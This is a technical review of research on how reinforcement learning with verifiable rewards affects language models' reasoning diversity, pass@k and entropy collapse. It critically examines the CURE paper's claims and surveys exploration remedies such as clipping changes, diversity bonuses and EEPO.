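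A base model may reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the same crossing appeared in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

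Other researchers prefer a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Invisible Leash* that RLVR looks better on this measure. Ordinary pass@k measures only whether at least one of $k$ responses has a correct answer, and the value of $k$ that matters depends on the use. Anyone who needs a single answer is better off with the trained model, even where the base model scores higher at $k = 256$. The trained model's lower score at large $k$ matters when a verifier can pick out one good response from hundreds, and for further training, which can only reinforce successes that the model samples.

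### Rare solutions and impossible ones

A model can still produce a solution after its pass@k falls, because a softmax gives every token, and therefore every response, a nonzero probability (apart from rounding). If the success rate on a problem drops from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%, but drawing ten times as many samples would restore the chance of a success to 92%. Even a very small probability can grow again if training obtains a success, for instance by sampling more, by starting from a partial solution or through progress on a related problem. This kind of training could not raise a probability of exactly zero, since no number of samples would produce the solution and the logit change $\eta\,\pi(y)\,A(y)$ would also be zero.

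Evaluation settings can also give some tokens zero probability, which makes a sharpened policy look narrower than it is. Yue and colleagues used a *top-p* setting of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. When a single token has more than 95%, the alternatives are never sampled, however large $k$ is.

Wu and colleagues define a model's *empirical support* as the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the model would probably produce any such answer within the sampling budget, which went up to 8,192 responses per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. They then counted the answers that both the base and the trained model found, and those that only one found.

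| Trained model | Found by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, even for ProRL, a long training run designed to sustain exploration. But the trained models kept between 93% and 99% of what the base models could find. Some answers near the cut-off will also appear or vanish by chance if the sampling is repeated. Chance could easily explain the difference for Phi4, but it is unlikely to explain the difference for ProRL.

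A controlled comparison suggests that the training objective contributes to the narrowing. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with DAPO and with *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. Pass@256 on Minerva fell from 63% to 55% with DAPO and rose to 67% with fine-tuning. On two AIME sets of 30 problems each, DAPO raised pass@256 by one problem and two problems. Fine-tuning also has an advantage apart from its objective, because the written solutions can contain steps that the model would rarely sample.

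Training produced real gains on a few puzzle tasks, where the trained model reliably solved instances that the base model almost never did. Wu and colleagues give two explanations. In some tasks, the base model could already do the separate steps but rarely combined them correctly. In others, it partly knew how to solve the problem but didn't put its answer in the format the verifier required.

Token entropy can rise even as a model's answers narrow. In ProRL's first version, average token entropy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.44 to 0.52 as the model varied its wording more, but the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Part of this drop reflects higher accuracy, since a model that always gives the right answer has an answer entropy of zero.

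### Groups that miss the rarer solution

The example with A and B used the exact gradient, but GRPO has only a group of samples to work with. A group can contain both correct and wrong responses, and so change the policy, without containing B at all. If the total success rate is $\mu$, B has probability $\tau$ and the group has $G$ responses, the chance of this is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G,$$

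as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show. The first term is the chance that B is absent. The other two remove zero-signal groups. At a success rate of 50%, the chance of an update that misses B is:

| Group size | B has 10% | B has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 49% |
| 4 | 57% | 84% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% |
| 32 | 3% | 72% |
| 128 | under 0.001% | 28% |

Such an update can lower B's probability. Suppose half the group is A and half is the wrong answer. With GRPO's advantages of +1 and −1 and a step size of 1, the success rate rises from 50% to 71%, but B drops from 10% to about 9.4%. The exact gradient raised B's probability on the first step.

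The risk is greatest at intermediate group sizes, because very small groups often provide no training signal and very large ones usually include B. Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Pass@1 rose only from 36.2% to 39.2% as group size increased from 2 to 32. The formula applies to one prompt at one point in training, so it can't predict which group size will give the lowest pass@256 after a full run.

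F-GRPO, a proposed remedy, multiplies a group's advantages by $(1 - \text{share correct})^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 0.5$. The weight is then 0.35 when seven of eight responses are correct and 0.94 when only one is. At a group size of 8, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%.

The base model's pass@256 was 70.5%, so F-GRPO roughly restored what plain GRPO had lost. Several other variants in the same experiments did better than the base model, including GRPO with groups of 2. RLVR therefore doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve, at least on the kind of problem it trains on. On benchmarks outside mathematics, the base model had a pass@256 of 70.7%, higher than every trained version.

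Plyusov and colleagues also tested mazes that each had only one correct route, and pass@k still dropped during GRPO training. The model had no alternative solutions to lose, so it must have become worse at some mazes while improving at others.

### Interference between problems

Losses of this kind can arise because all the prompts share one set of parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, estimate the effect of an update on problem $x$ with response $y$ on another problem $x'$ with response $y'$:

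$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x').$$

The dot product is positive if the same parameter changes make both responses more likely. If it is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to the first problem makes the correct answer to the second less likely, which Nguyen and colleagues call *negative interference*. The list of prompts matters here because it determines which problems the shared parameters are trained on.

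Most successes in training come from problems the model already solves fairly often. Problems it never solves supply no signal, and the model can still get worse at them through interference from training on other problems. Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 problems and tracked solutions that the base model had written. As training went on, the policy gave the correct ones less and less probability. Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, while average accuracy kept rising. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference went with larger drops in pass@128, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

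The mix of training prompts can affect which solution method a model keeps using. For example, Qwen2.5-Math sometimes solves a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped using code during training, even on Minerva, where code had initially been more accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues' data-selection method, SELF, trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always picks its likeliest token. It also adds a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, the results were:

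| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| SELF | 30.4% | 71.7% |

SELF beat the base model at large $k$ in most comparisons, with three exceptions among the smaller models. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, their effects can't be separated using these scores.

More recently, Cai and colleagues also report gains at large $k$. They use repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, give the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then use reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both improved over the base models for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The teacher supplies reasoning that the model would rarely sample, so this result is compatible with the finding that RLVR on a model's own samples adds little. Yue and colleagues had already found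 that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model even at large $k$.

### Successes that a later objective needs

Laboratories usually train a model for several objectives in turn, and narrowing in one stage can reduce the range of responses the next stage can learn from. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics alone and then tested it on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark in which a program checks that responses obey rules on matters such as length or format. Average success rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

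Training in the other direction, on instruction following, made responses to AIME problems increasingly open with an answer instead of a derivation, and the chance of finding a correct answer fell at every budget from 4 to 32 samples. On AIME prompts, the first token's probabilities shifted 10 to 107 times as much as those in the interior of the response, depending on the model and the training task. When Wei and colleagues controlled the opening directly, it changed how often the model found a correct answer. After training, the same prompts led to different responses because the first few tokens had changed.

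Wei and colleagues then switched the instruction-trained model to mathematics. At the switch, 33.6% of prompts had both right and wrong responses among 32 samples. Twenty steps later, only 1.6% did. Much of that drop came from prompts the model now answered correctly all 32 times, whose share grew to 47.7%. But the model still failed every time on 50.8% of prompts, and almost none had the mixed results that provide a training signal. They ran each configuration only once, so the size of these effects could differ in another run.

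## The claim that static starts cause entropy collapse

A policy can narrow wherever its episodes begin, because each update favours the correct solution that the model already samples more often. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, blame the starts instead. CURE is also the name of their training method, in which the model restarts from the middle of its own solutions. Their argument has four premises:

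1. Once entropy collapses, accuracy stops improving early in training.
2. Earlier remedies adjust how the model learns from its responses. Some add a reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting from the original model, and others restrain the updates to certain tokens.
3. All these remedies keep a fixed set of prompts and fixed verifier signals.
4. Training on a static distribution of states quickly narrows the space that the model explores.

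They conclude that collapse is "almost guaranteed" under a static distribution, and that the remedy is to change where the model starts.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which blurs the difference between the prompts and the states after them. In ordinary RLVR, the prompts are static, but the states after them shift with the policy. A more careful premise would be that a policy which always starts from the prompt gets little practice in states it has nearly stopped visiting. That is true and helps explain why narrowing is hard to reverse, but it doesn't explain why the policy stopped visiting those states.

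The third premise also applies to CURE. Its problems and verifier stay the same throughout training, and it adds only a partial solution after the problem.

### How CURE creates new starts

CURE's first stage starts as usual, except that the model writes only 4 complete responses to each problem. CURE then finds the 20 tokens in each response where the policy entropy is highest, picks one at random, and cuts the response just before it. The problem and the text before the cut form a new prompt, from which the model writes 3 continuations. The 4 original responses and their 12 continuations make a group of 16.

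At high-entropy positions, a solution could often go in different directions. After "the two triangles share an angle", for example, a model might give similar probabilities to "so", "but" and "alternatively", while in a simple multiplication it would give almost all the probability to one digit at each step. Li and colleagues plotted entropy along two AIME solutions and found that many of the peaks fell on connecting words or words that set the direction of the reasoning.

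The rest of the first stage follows DAPO. The system discards zero-signal groups and compares each response's reward with the average of all 16. This comparison is imprecise because the 16 responses begin from up to five different states. Suppose half the group is correct, and one prefix leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. A correct continuation from that prefix scores 0.5 above the group's average, but only 0.1 above the average for its own starting state. These errors roughly cancel over many groups, so they mostly add noise to the update.

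Training does not adjust the probabilities of the prefix tokens in the 12 continuations, but it does adjust them in the 4 original responses, where each prefix first appeared. Li and colleagues' claim that the new start stays unfamiliar because training never rewards the model for reaching it is therefore too strong. They acknowledge the exception but consider 4 responses in 16 a small share. The model also wrote each prefix itself, so the new start is a state the policy already samples, and CURE trains the model from it four times instead of once.

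Two other effects could help keep entropy up. The first is that rare tokens get more trials. If the original response had a 10% chance of taking a token at the cut point, the chance that at least one of the four responses takes it is 34%. When that token leads to a correct answer, training makes it more likely and the probabilities at that point spread out.

The other effect is that CURE trains the first tokens after the problem on only 4 responses, whereas 16 ordinary responses would all train them. Wei and colleagues found that training shifted the first token's probabilities much more than those in the interior of a response, so training the first tokens on fewer responses might slow the collapse. Li and colleagues did not test either effect separately.

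In the second stage, CURE stops making new prompts and trains the model on the original problems with plain DAPO for 100 steps. Li and colleagues intend this stage as exploitation, in which the model uses the variety from the first stage to become more accurate.

### Results on six mathematics benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, the set of about 17,000 problems released with DAPO. They averaged accuracy over 32 responses per problem on three competition sets and scored a single response per problem on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

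| Model | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 26.2% |
| KL-Cov | 50.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% |
| CURE, stage one | 52.1% |
| CURE, stage two | 54.3% |

KL-Cov and Clip-Cov restrain the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, and NFT learns from the model's own wrong answers. The 5% gain over other methods reported in the abstract is relative, since CURE's final score is 54.3 and NFT's is 51.7, a difference of 2.6 points. Li and colleagues released the paper on 14 August 2025 and revised it ten days later without changing the 5% figure in the abstract.

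The comparison is less rigorous than the table suggests. Li and colleagues trained KL-Cov and Clip-Cov themselves but took NFT's scores from the paper that introduced it. The six-benchmark comparison also omits plain DAPO, the method closest to CURE. In a smaller comparison on four of those benchmarks, DAPO averages 52.0%. NFT averages about 52% on the same four, so DAPO would probably have been among the strongest baselines.

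CURE's first stage, which used new start states, finished only 0.4 points ahead of NFT. The other 2.2 points of its lead came in the second stage, when every episode began at an ordinary prompt. More than half of that second-stage gain came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.7%. The scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench are identical to the decimal in both stages, which would be unlikely if the two stages were evaluated separately.

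The first stage may have prepared the model for the second, as Li and colleagues believe. To show this, they would have to compare CURE with DAPO after the same total amount of training, but the published tables contain no such comparison. The second stage also raised the limit on response length in training from 2,596 to 3,584 tokens, which alone could have helped on problems with long solutions.

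Their two accounts of entropy in the second stage are hard to reconcile. They report in one place that it did not fall when they sampled at temperature 1.0, the temperature used in training, and in another that it was markedly lower than in the first stage.

### Random and high-entropy cut points

The most informative experiment in the paper changes only how CURE chooses the cut point. One version draws it from the 20 highest-entropy positions and the other from all positions. Both versions had only first-stage training.

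| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, static starts | 31.0 | 80.8 | 40.1 | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| DAPO, static starts | 28.9 | 84.7 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| CURE, random cut points | 35.7 | 80.3 | 41.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| CURE, high-entropy cut points | 33.4 | 82.7 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 53.7 |

The version with random cut points averaged 0.6 points below DAPO, even though it gives the model a new start for every response and draws on a wider range of positions than the high-entropy version. If static starts were the main obstacle, random cuts should have removed much of it. Li and colleagues conclude that unguided prefixes are ineffective and that the location of the cut is what matters, which fits poorly with the claim that the problem is static starts.

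The differences are small, though, and the table gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs. The comparison also depends heavily on Minerva, where each model gave only one response per question. Without Minerva, random cut points average 54.7%, ahead of DAPO at 53.5% and close to high-entropy cut points at 55.5%. Read cautiously, the experiment found no clear benefit from random new starts and a modest benefit from well-chosen ones. Switching from GRPO to DAPO without changing the starts gained 2.8 points, more than the 1.7 gained by adding high-entropy cut points to DAPO.

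The effect on entropy was larger. On the training problems, entropy rose 73% above its initial level with random cut points and 137% with high-entropy ones. Despite this increase, random cut points did not raise the average score above DAPO's.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes that combination less surprising. It compares six training objectives on models of two sizes and finds that overall token entropy does not consistently track reasoning performance. Failed responses kept higher token entropy than correct ones. The range of distinct correct solutions shrank in every trained model for which the study could report it, although this measure relied on another model to judge whether each solution was valid.

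CURE's evidence of variety is also about wording rather than strategy. On AIME problems, uses of the word "verify" rose from 33 to 188 after the first stage, and uses of "check" rose from 47 to 58. More checking may well be useful, but pass@k at large $k$ would test variety better, and the benchmark tables give only average accuracy.

Several other studies have compared ways of choosing cut points, and high-entropy positions usually win. *TreeRL* (2025) tested this in sampling, without any training, on 500 competition problems. The model wrote some responses and then branched off from them. At two sampling budgets, it solved:

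| Sampling method | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | 52.4% | 67.4% |
| Random branch points | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| High-entropy branch points | 56.9% | 71.0% |

Here random branching did beat always starting afresh, but it also used 22% more text at the smaller budget and 13% more at the larger one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra sampling.

The closest replication in training is *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the idea to an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Branching at the highest-entropy steps scored 67.8, against 65.2 for equally spaced steps, 64.5 for random ones and 60.8 for the lowest-entropy ones. The reported spread for each score is 1.3 to 1.7 points. Branching at the lowest-entropy steps did worse than GRPO with the same number of responses and no new starts, because the continuations were nearly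 identical.

One weakness of ranking positions by token entropy is that the top positions in a response tend to lie close together. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), the pass rate rose from 12.0 to 14.0 when branch points had to be separated by at least 5% of the response, and to 15.3 at 10%. CURE cuts each response only once, so its branches can't lie close together in the same way, but all 20 candidates in a response might still come from a single passage.

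### A weak claim and a strong one

The case for CURE conflates two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that well-chosen new starts help a model keep exploring and reach higher accuracy. The strong claim is that static starts make entropy collapse inevitable, or nearly so. A successful run with new starts supports the weak claim but is little evidence for the strong one, which is about runs without them.

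Even one run with static starts and healthy entropy counts against the strong claim, and the CURE paper includes such runs. Li and colleagues plotted entropy for several methods trained from the same fixed prompts. Entropy fell rapidly towards zero with GRPO but levelled off at a moderate value with DAPO and Clip-Cov. With KL-Cov, it stayed fairly low at first and then rose markedly late in training. Static starts can't explain these differences because all the runs had them, so something else must.

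*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* provides a cleaner test on the same model and the same 17,000 problems. The only change was to *clipping*, which limits how far a batch of responses can change a token's probability. With the usual limits, entropy was 0.018 at the end of training. With the looser upper limit that DAPO uses, entropy rose during training and ended at 0.539.

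A defender could reply that "almost guaranteed" refers to training with ordinary clipping. Cui and colleagues did find that entropy fell towards zero in all 11 of the models they trained in the ordinary way. But those runs combined static starts with an ordinary update rule, so they can't show which of the two was responsible. Separating them takes four kinds of run:

| | Static starts | New starts at high-entropy positions |
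|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping | Entropy falls towards zero | Not tested in CURE |
| DAPO's looser clipping | Entropy levels off or rises | Entropy rises 137% |

CURE's first stage uses DAPO's looser clipping as well as new starts. Adding the new starts clearly raised entropy further than DAPO alone did. The strong claim depends on whether new starts would prevent collapse under ordinary clipping, and Li and colleagues did not test this. They tested one model and name the restriction to the Qwen family as a limitation.

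Looser clipping doesn't reliably prevent entropy collapse either. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), entropy declined steadily in runs that combined it with a fixed set of problems, but stayed roughly level across various models and datasets in runs that kept supplying new variants of the problems. This suggests that changing the prompts matters, and it comes closer to testing their effect than anything in CURE, whose problem list never changes.

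The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) nonetheless reports the strong claim as a finding. It credits CURE with showing that sampling from a fixed initial state biases models towards deterministic behaviour and low diversity.

### What happens with fewer or less varied prompts

All of CURE's runs used the same 17,000 problems, so they can't show whether a narrower set of prompts lowers entropy. Studies that did vary the prompts support the more moderate claim that entropy falls further when prompts are few or similar.

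*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* uses CURE's model and dataset to compare training on the full dataset with training on subsets, keeping all other settings identical. Some subsets were random. Others came only from the largest of 1,000 clusters of similar problems, which should make them less varied. The smallest of these used 9 clusters.

| Problems | Final entropy, random subset | Final entropy, clustered subset |
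|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 (all) | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 10,001 | 0.118 | 0.114 |
| 5,031 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 2,538 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| 1,246 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 616 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

Removing more than nine tenths of the problems lowered entropy by only about a quarter. Halving the set again, to 616 problems, cut the remaining entropy by roughly 70%. At equal size, the clustered subset usually ended with lower entropy than the random one, but the differences were small and in one case the random subset ended lower. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the sudden drop at 616 problems needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a threshold.

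The model trained on 616 clustered problems had an average accuracy of 45.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than the 44.1% for the model trained on the full set. Its pass@64 was lower, at 69.6% against 74.4%.

Increasing the number of updates per batch lowered entropy more than discarding 96% of the problems did. Training in these experiments normally used one update per batch of responses. With all 17,000 problems, using four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018.

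Small prompt sets have the same effect in other subjects. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied fields with little training data, such as medicine and physics, and found much lower entropy when training on 32 problems instead of 1,000. Mixing 1,000 randomly chosen commonsense questions into the small set noticeably raised entropy on the original subject, even though the added questions contained no relevant knowledge. It was still well below the entropy on the commonsense questions.

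Adding 384 selected commonsense questions to 32 medical problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy in medicine from 41.7% to 42.0%, compared with 44.7% for 1,000 medical problems. The gains in physics and programming were between one and two points. To improve on these results, Liu and colleagues added a reward for matching the entropy patterns seen on the commonsense questions, which changes the reward rather than the starts.

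*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) also reports significantly lower entropy after training on selected subsets than after training on the full data. The selection favoured the most influential problems, so the lower entropy could reflect which problems were kept as well as how many.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, removed the influence of correct answers by giving every response a random reward between 0 and 1. They trained OLMo 3, an open model, on a static set of either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 prompts from a mixture of subjects. Entropy fell slightly with the narrow set and rose with the broad one. They argue that repetition on a few prompts pulls the policy towards the responses it already sampled most often.

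The two sets differ in subject as well as size, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It does show that higher entropy is not always an improvement. With the broad set, the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 got worse at mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following at about step 400, just as its entropy rose sharply. With the narrow set, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, but its scores on the other two tests dropped by only two or three points.

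Random rewards are an extreme case, but runs with a real verifier can fail in a similar way. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examines runs that failed partway through training. Across models and datasets, entropy was rising when the reward collapsed, and suppressing the updates that raised entropy made training more stable.

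## Encouraging exploration while the starts stay fixed

Most remedies for lost exploration keep the training prompts fixed and instead change how far an update can move a token's probability, what earns reward, or how the model samples its responses. If such changes preserve a range of solutions, the fixed prompts can't be the cause of the loss. Solving a problem that the model has always failed is a harder test, because a method can preserve several known solutions to one problem without finding any solution to another.

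### Changing the update

Clipping compares a token's current probability with the probability it had when the model sampled the response. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two and $A$ the response's advantage. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

to the objective, where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearer limit. In a correct response, the push to make a token more likely stops once $r$ reaches $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. With the usual value of 0.2, a token at 1% stops gaining at 1.2%. A token at 90% would stop only at 108%, which it can never reach, so the limit holds back rare tokens and leaves common ones free.

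*DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 0.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. It keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because a looser one would let training drive the probability of rare tokens to zero. If every batch moved a token's probability exactly to its limit, going from 1% to 50% would take 16 batches instead of 22. Adding Clip-Higher to a run with Qwen2.5-32B raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. Replacing zero-signal groups later raised it from 42% to 50%, but that step discards the problems the model keeps failing. Clip-Higher helps make a rare token more likely only after the model has already produced a successful response containing it.

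Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, instead limit updates to common tokens. Training lowers entropy fastest through tokens that are already likely and appear in above-average responses. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* that Clip-Cov leaves a small share of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them in and penalises changes to their probabilities. In the earlier example with two correct solutions, either method would slow the rise in the likelier one's probability, but neither would help a model that had sampled no correct solution.

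A third approach protects rare tokens from being unlearned. When a response fails, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it, including a sensible "wait" or "perhaps" that opened a new line of reasoning. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, counter this with a method called Lp-Reg. It copies the model's next-token probabilities, removes every token below 2% of the likeliest token's probability, and rescales the rest to add up to one. If the likeliest token has 80%, the cut-off is 1.6%, so "wait" at 3% stays and an irrelevant "cost" at 0.1% goes. The objective then includes the penalty

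$$\beta \sum_v \pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\pi(v)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the filtered copy and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a retained token approaches zero. It applies only where a response with a negative advantage contains one of the least likely tokens in the batch (the lowest 1% for the 14-billion-parameter model) and that token has survived the filter.

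Huang and colleagues compared several methods on DAPO's 17,000 problems. The scores are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 47.3% | 51.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 8 | 51.5% | 56.2% |
| KL-Cov | 8 | 50.0% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 1 | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| Lp-Reg | 1 | 52.5% | 60.2% |

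On the 14-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO with one update per batch did as well as KL-Cov and better than Clip-Higher. Much of the problem those two methods corrected there seems to have come from reusing each batch eight times. Both methods kept an advantage on the larger model. Each figure is the best score during training, so runs that later collapsed look better than they were at the end.

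Training collapsed without Lp-Reg's filter. Protecting the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of those with the lowest probability, did not help. Many of the high-entropy tokens were mathematical terms or formatting symbols, which casts doubt on CURE's assumption that high entropy marks a fork in the reasoning. Huang and colleagues report accuracy but not pass@k, so it is unclear whether Lp-Reg helps the model solve more problems or only solve the same ones more reliably. If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and Lp-Reg's penalty does not apply.

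ProRL, the long training run that Wu and colleagues examined, addresses a different obstacle. Many systems penalise the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, and over a long run this penalty can grow until it blocks further learning. According to Deng and colleagues, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with the current model and clears the optimiser's stored state. Episodes still begin in the same states, but a longer run gives rare successes more chances to appear. ProRL's developers say the training expanded the model's reasoning boundary, though by Wu and colleagues' count, its second version lost more correct answers than it gained.

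### Changing what earns reward

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its token probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it lowered accuracy on both models, by 7 points on one and 25 on the other. They attribute the drop to the bonus making irrelevant tokens more likely along with useful ones. In *EEPO* (2025), a bonus improved GRPO's average on three smaller models by 1.2 to 2.9 points, after the researchers chose the best of several strengths. A bonus still has an effect when every response fails, but it only makes the text less predictable. It did not help with unsolved problems in the tests for POPE, a method that starts the model partway through a correct solution.

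Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward differences between whole responses. They average the network's internal activations over the tokens of response $i$ to get a vector $h_i$, and compute the bonus

$$b_i = h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i,$$

where $j$ runs over the group, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant. The total reward is the verifier's reward plus $\beta b_i$. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same vector and the eighth points in an unrelated direction. With a very small $\lambda$, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7 and the eighth gets about 1.

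This bonus gives GRPO something to learn from even when all eight responses are wrong. Under the standard formula, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\beta$. The unusual response therefore gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as a single correct response among eight would get. The model then learns to write more responses like it, whether or not they are closer to the answer.

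Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, and it needed 80 responses per problem on AIME 2024 to match what the GRPO-trained model achieved with 256. The bonus preserved or improved the base model's pass@k, while GRPO lowered it at large $k$. The new model's responses to MATH problems were also less likely under the base model, whereas the GRPO-trained model's were more likely. The bonus therefore moved the model away from the base model's usual responses, but unlikely responses can be wrong, so this result doesn't measure how many problems the model solved for the first time.

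Poly-EPO, from Orney and colleagues, scores sets of responses instead of single ones. A second language model sorts the responses to each prompt by strategy. For a set of $n$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the score is

$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right) \times \frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}.$$

The advantage of a response is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. For example, four responses to a geometry problem might be two correct solutions using coordinates, a correct one using similar triangles, and a wrong one using a third approach. With sets of two, the coordinate solutions each get an advantage of 0, the similar-triangles solution gets +1/6, and the wrong one gets −1/6. GRPO would reinforce all three correct solutions equally.

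Training can even favor a wrong response over correct ones. If three responses are correct by the same method and the fourth tries something new and fails, scoring them in sets of three gives the failure about +0.03 and each correct response about −0.01. This encourages the model to keep trying the unfinished strategy and slightly discourages the method that already works. But each set's score is its diversity multiplied by its average reward, so if all the responses fail, every set scores zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

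Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The base model began to overtake GRPO at 32 attempts, and it also overtook GRPO with a separate diversity bonus. Poly-EPO's pass@k kept improving as attempts increased, with gains of up to 20%. The number of distinct strategies among its correct responses rose during training, while GRPO's began to fall after about 200 steps. The same judge model supplied the training signal and this measurement, so the model might have learned to score well with the judge without varying its strategies. Poly-EPO's responses also diverged from one another earlier, a simpler measure that does not involve the judge.

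Both diversity methods found at least one correct response on more training prompts than GRPO did for much of the run. This is promising, but with only eight responses per prompt, many of the extra successes could be on problems the base model solves occasionally.

### Changing how the model samples

Raising the temperature makes every token choice more random, including those in the middle of a calculation. In *EEPO*'s experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at a temperature of about 1.2 and dropped sharply at 1.5. Higher temperatures also slowed training of a larger model by about 30% because its responses grew longer.

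*EEPO* steers the model away from its recent responses instead. It samples half the group of responses, takes one training step on a temporary copy of the model to make those responses less likely, and samples the other half from the copy. The training step penalizes a token with probability $p$ by $-\log(1-p)$. This penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 90% and only 0.1 at 10%, so the step mostly suppresses the model's most probable tokens. *EEPO* takes this step only when average entropy has dropped below 0.3, and it discards the copy after each round.

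*EEPO* reports higher average accuracy than GRPO on three models, rising from 21.0% to 26.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.6% to 23.4% for a small Llama model, and from 34.7% to 38.3% for Qwen3-8B. About 70% of the Qwen2.5-3B gain came from AMC 2023, and the improvement on AIME 2024 was one problem in thirty. *EEPO* also reports better pass@k on AMC 2023, but does not test problems that the base model never solves.

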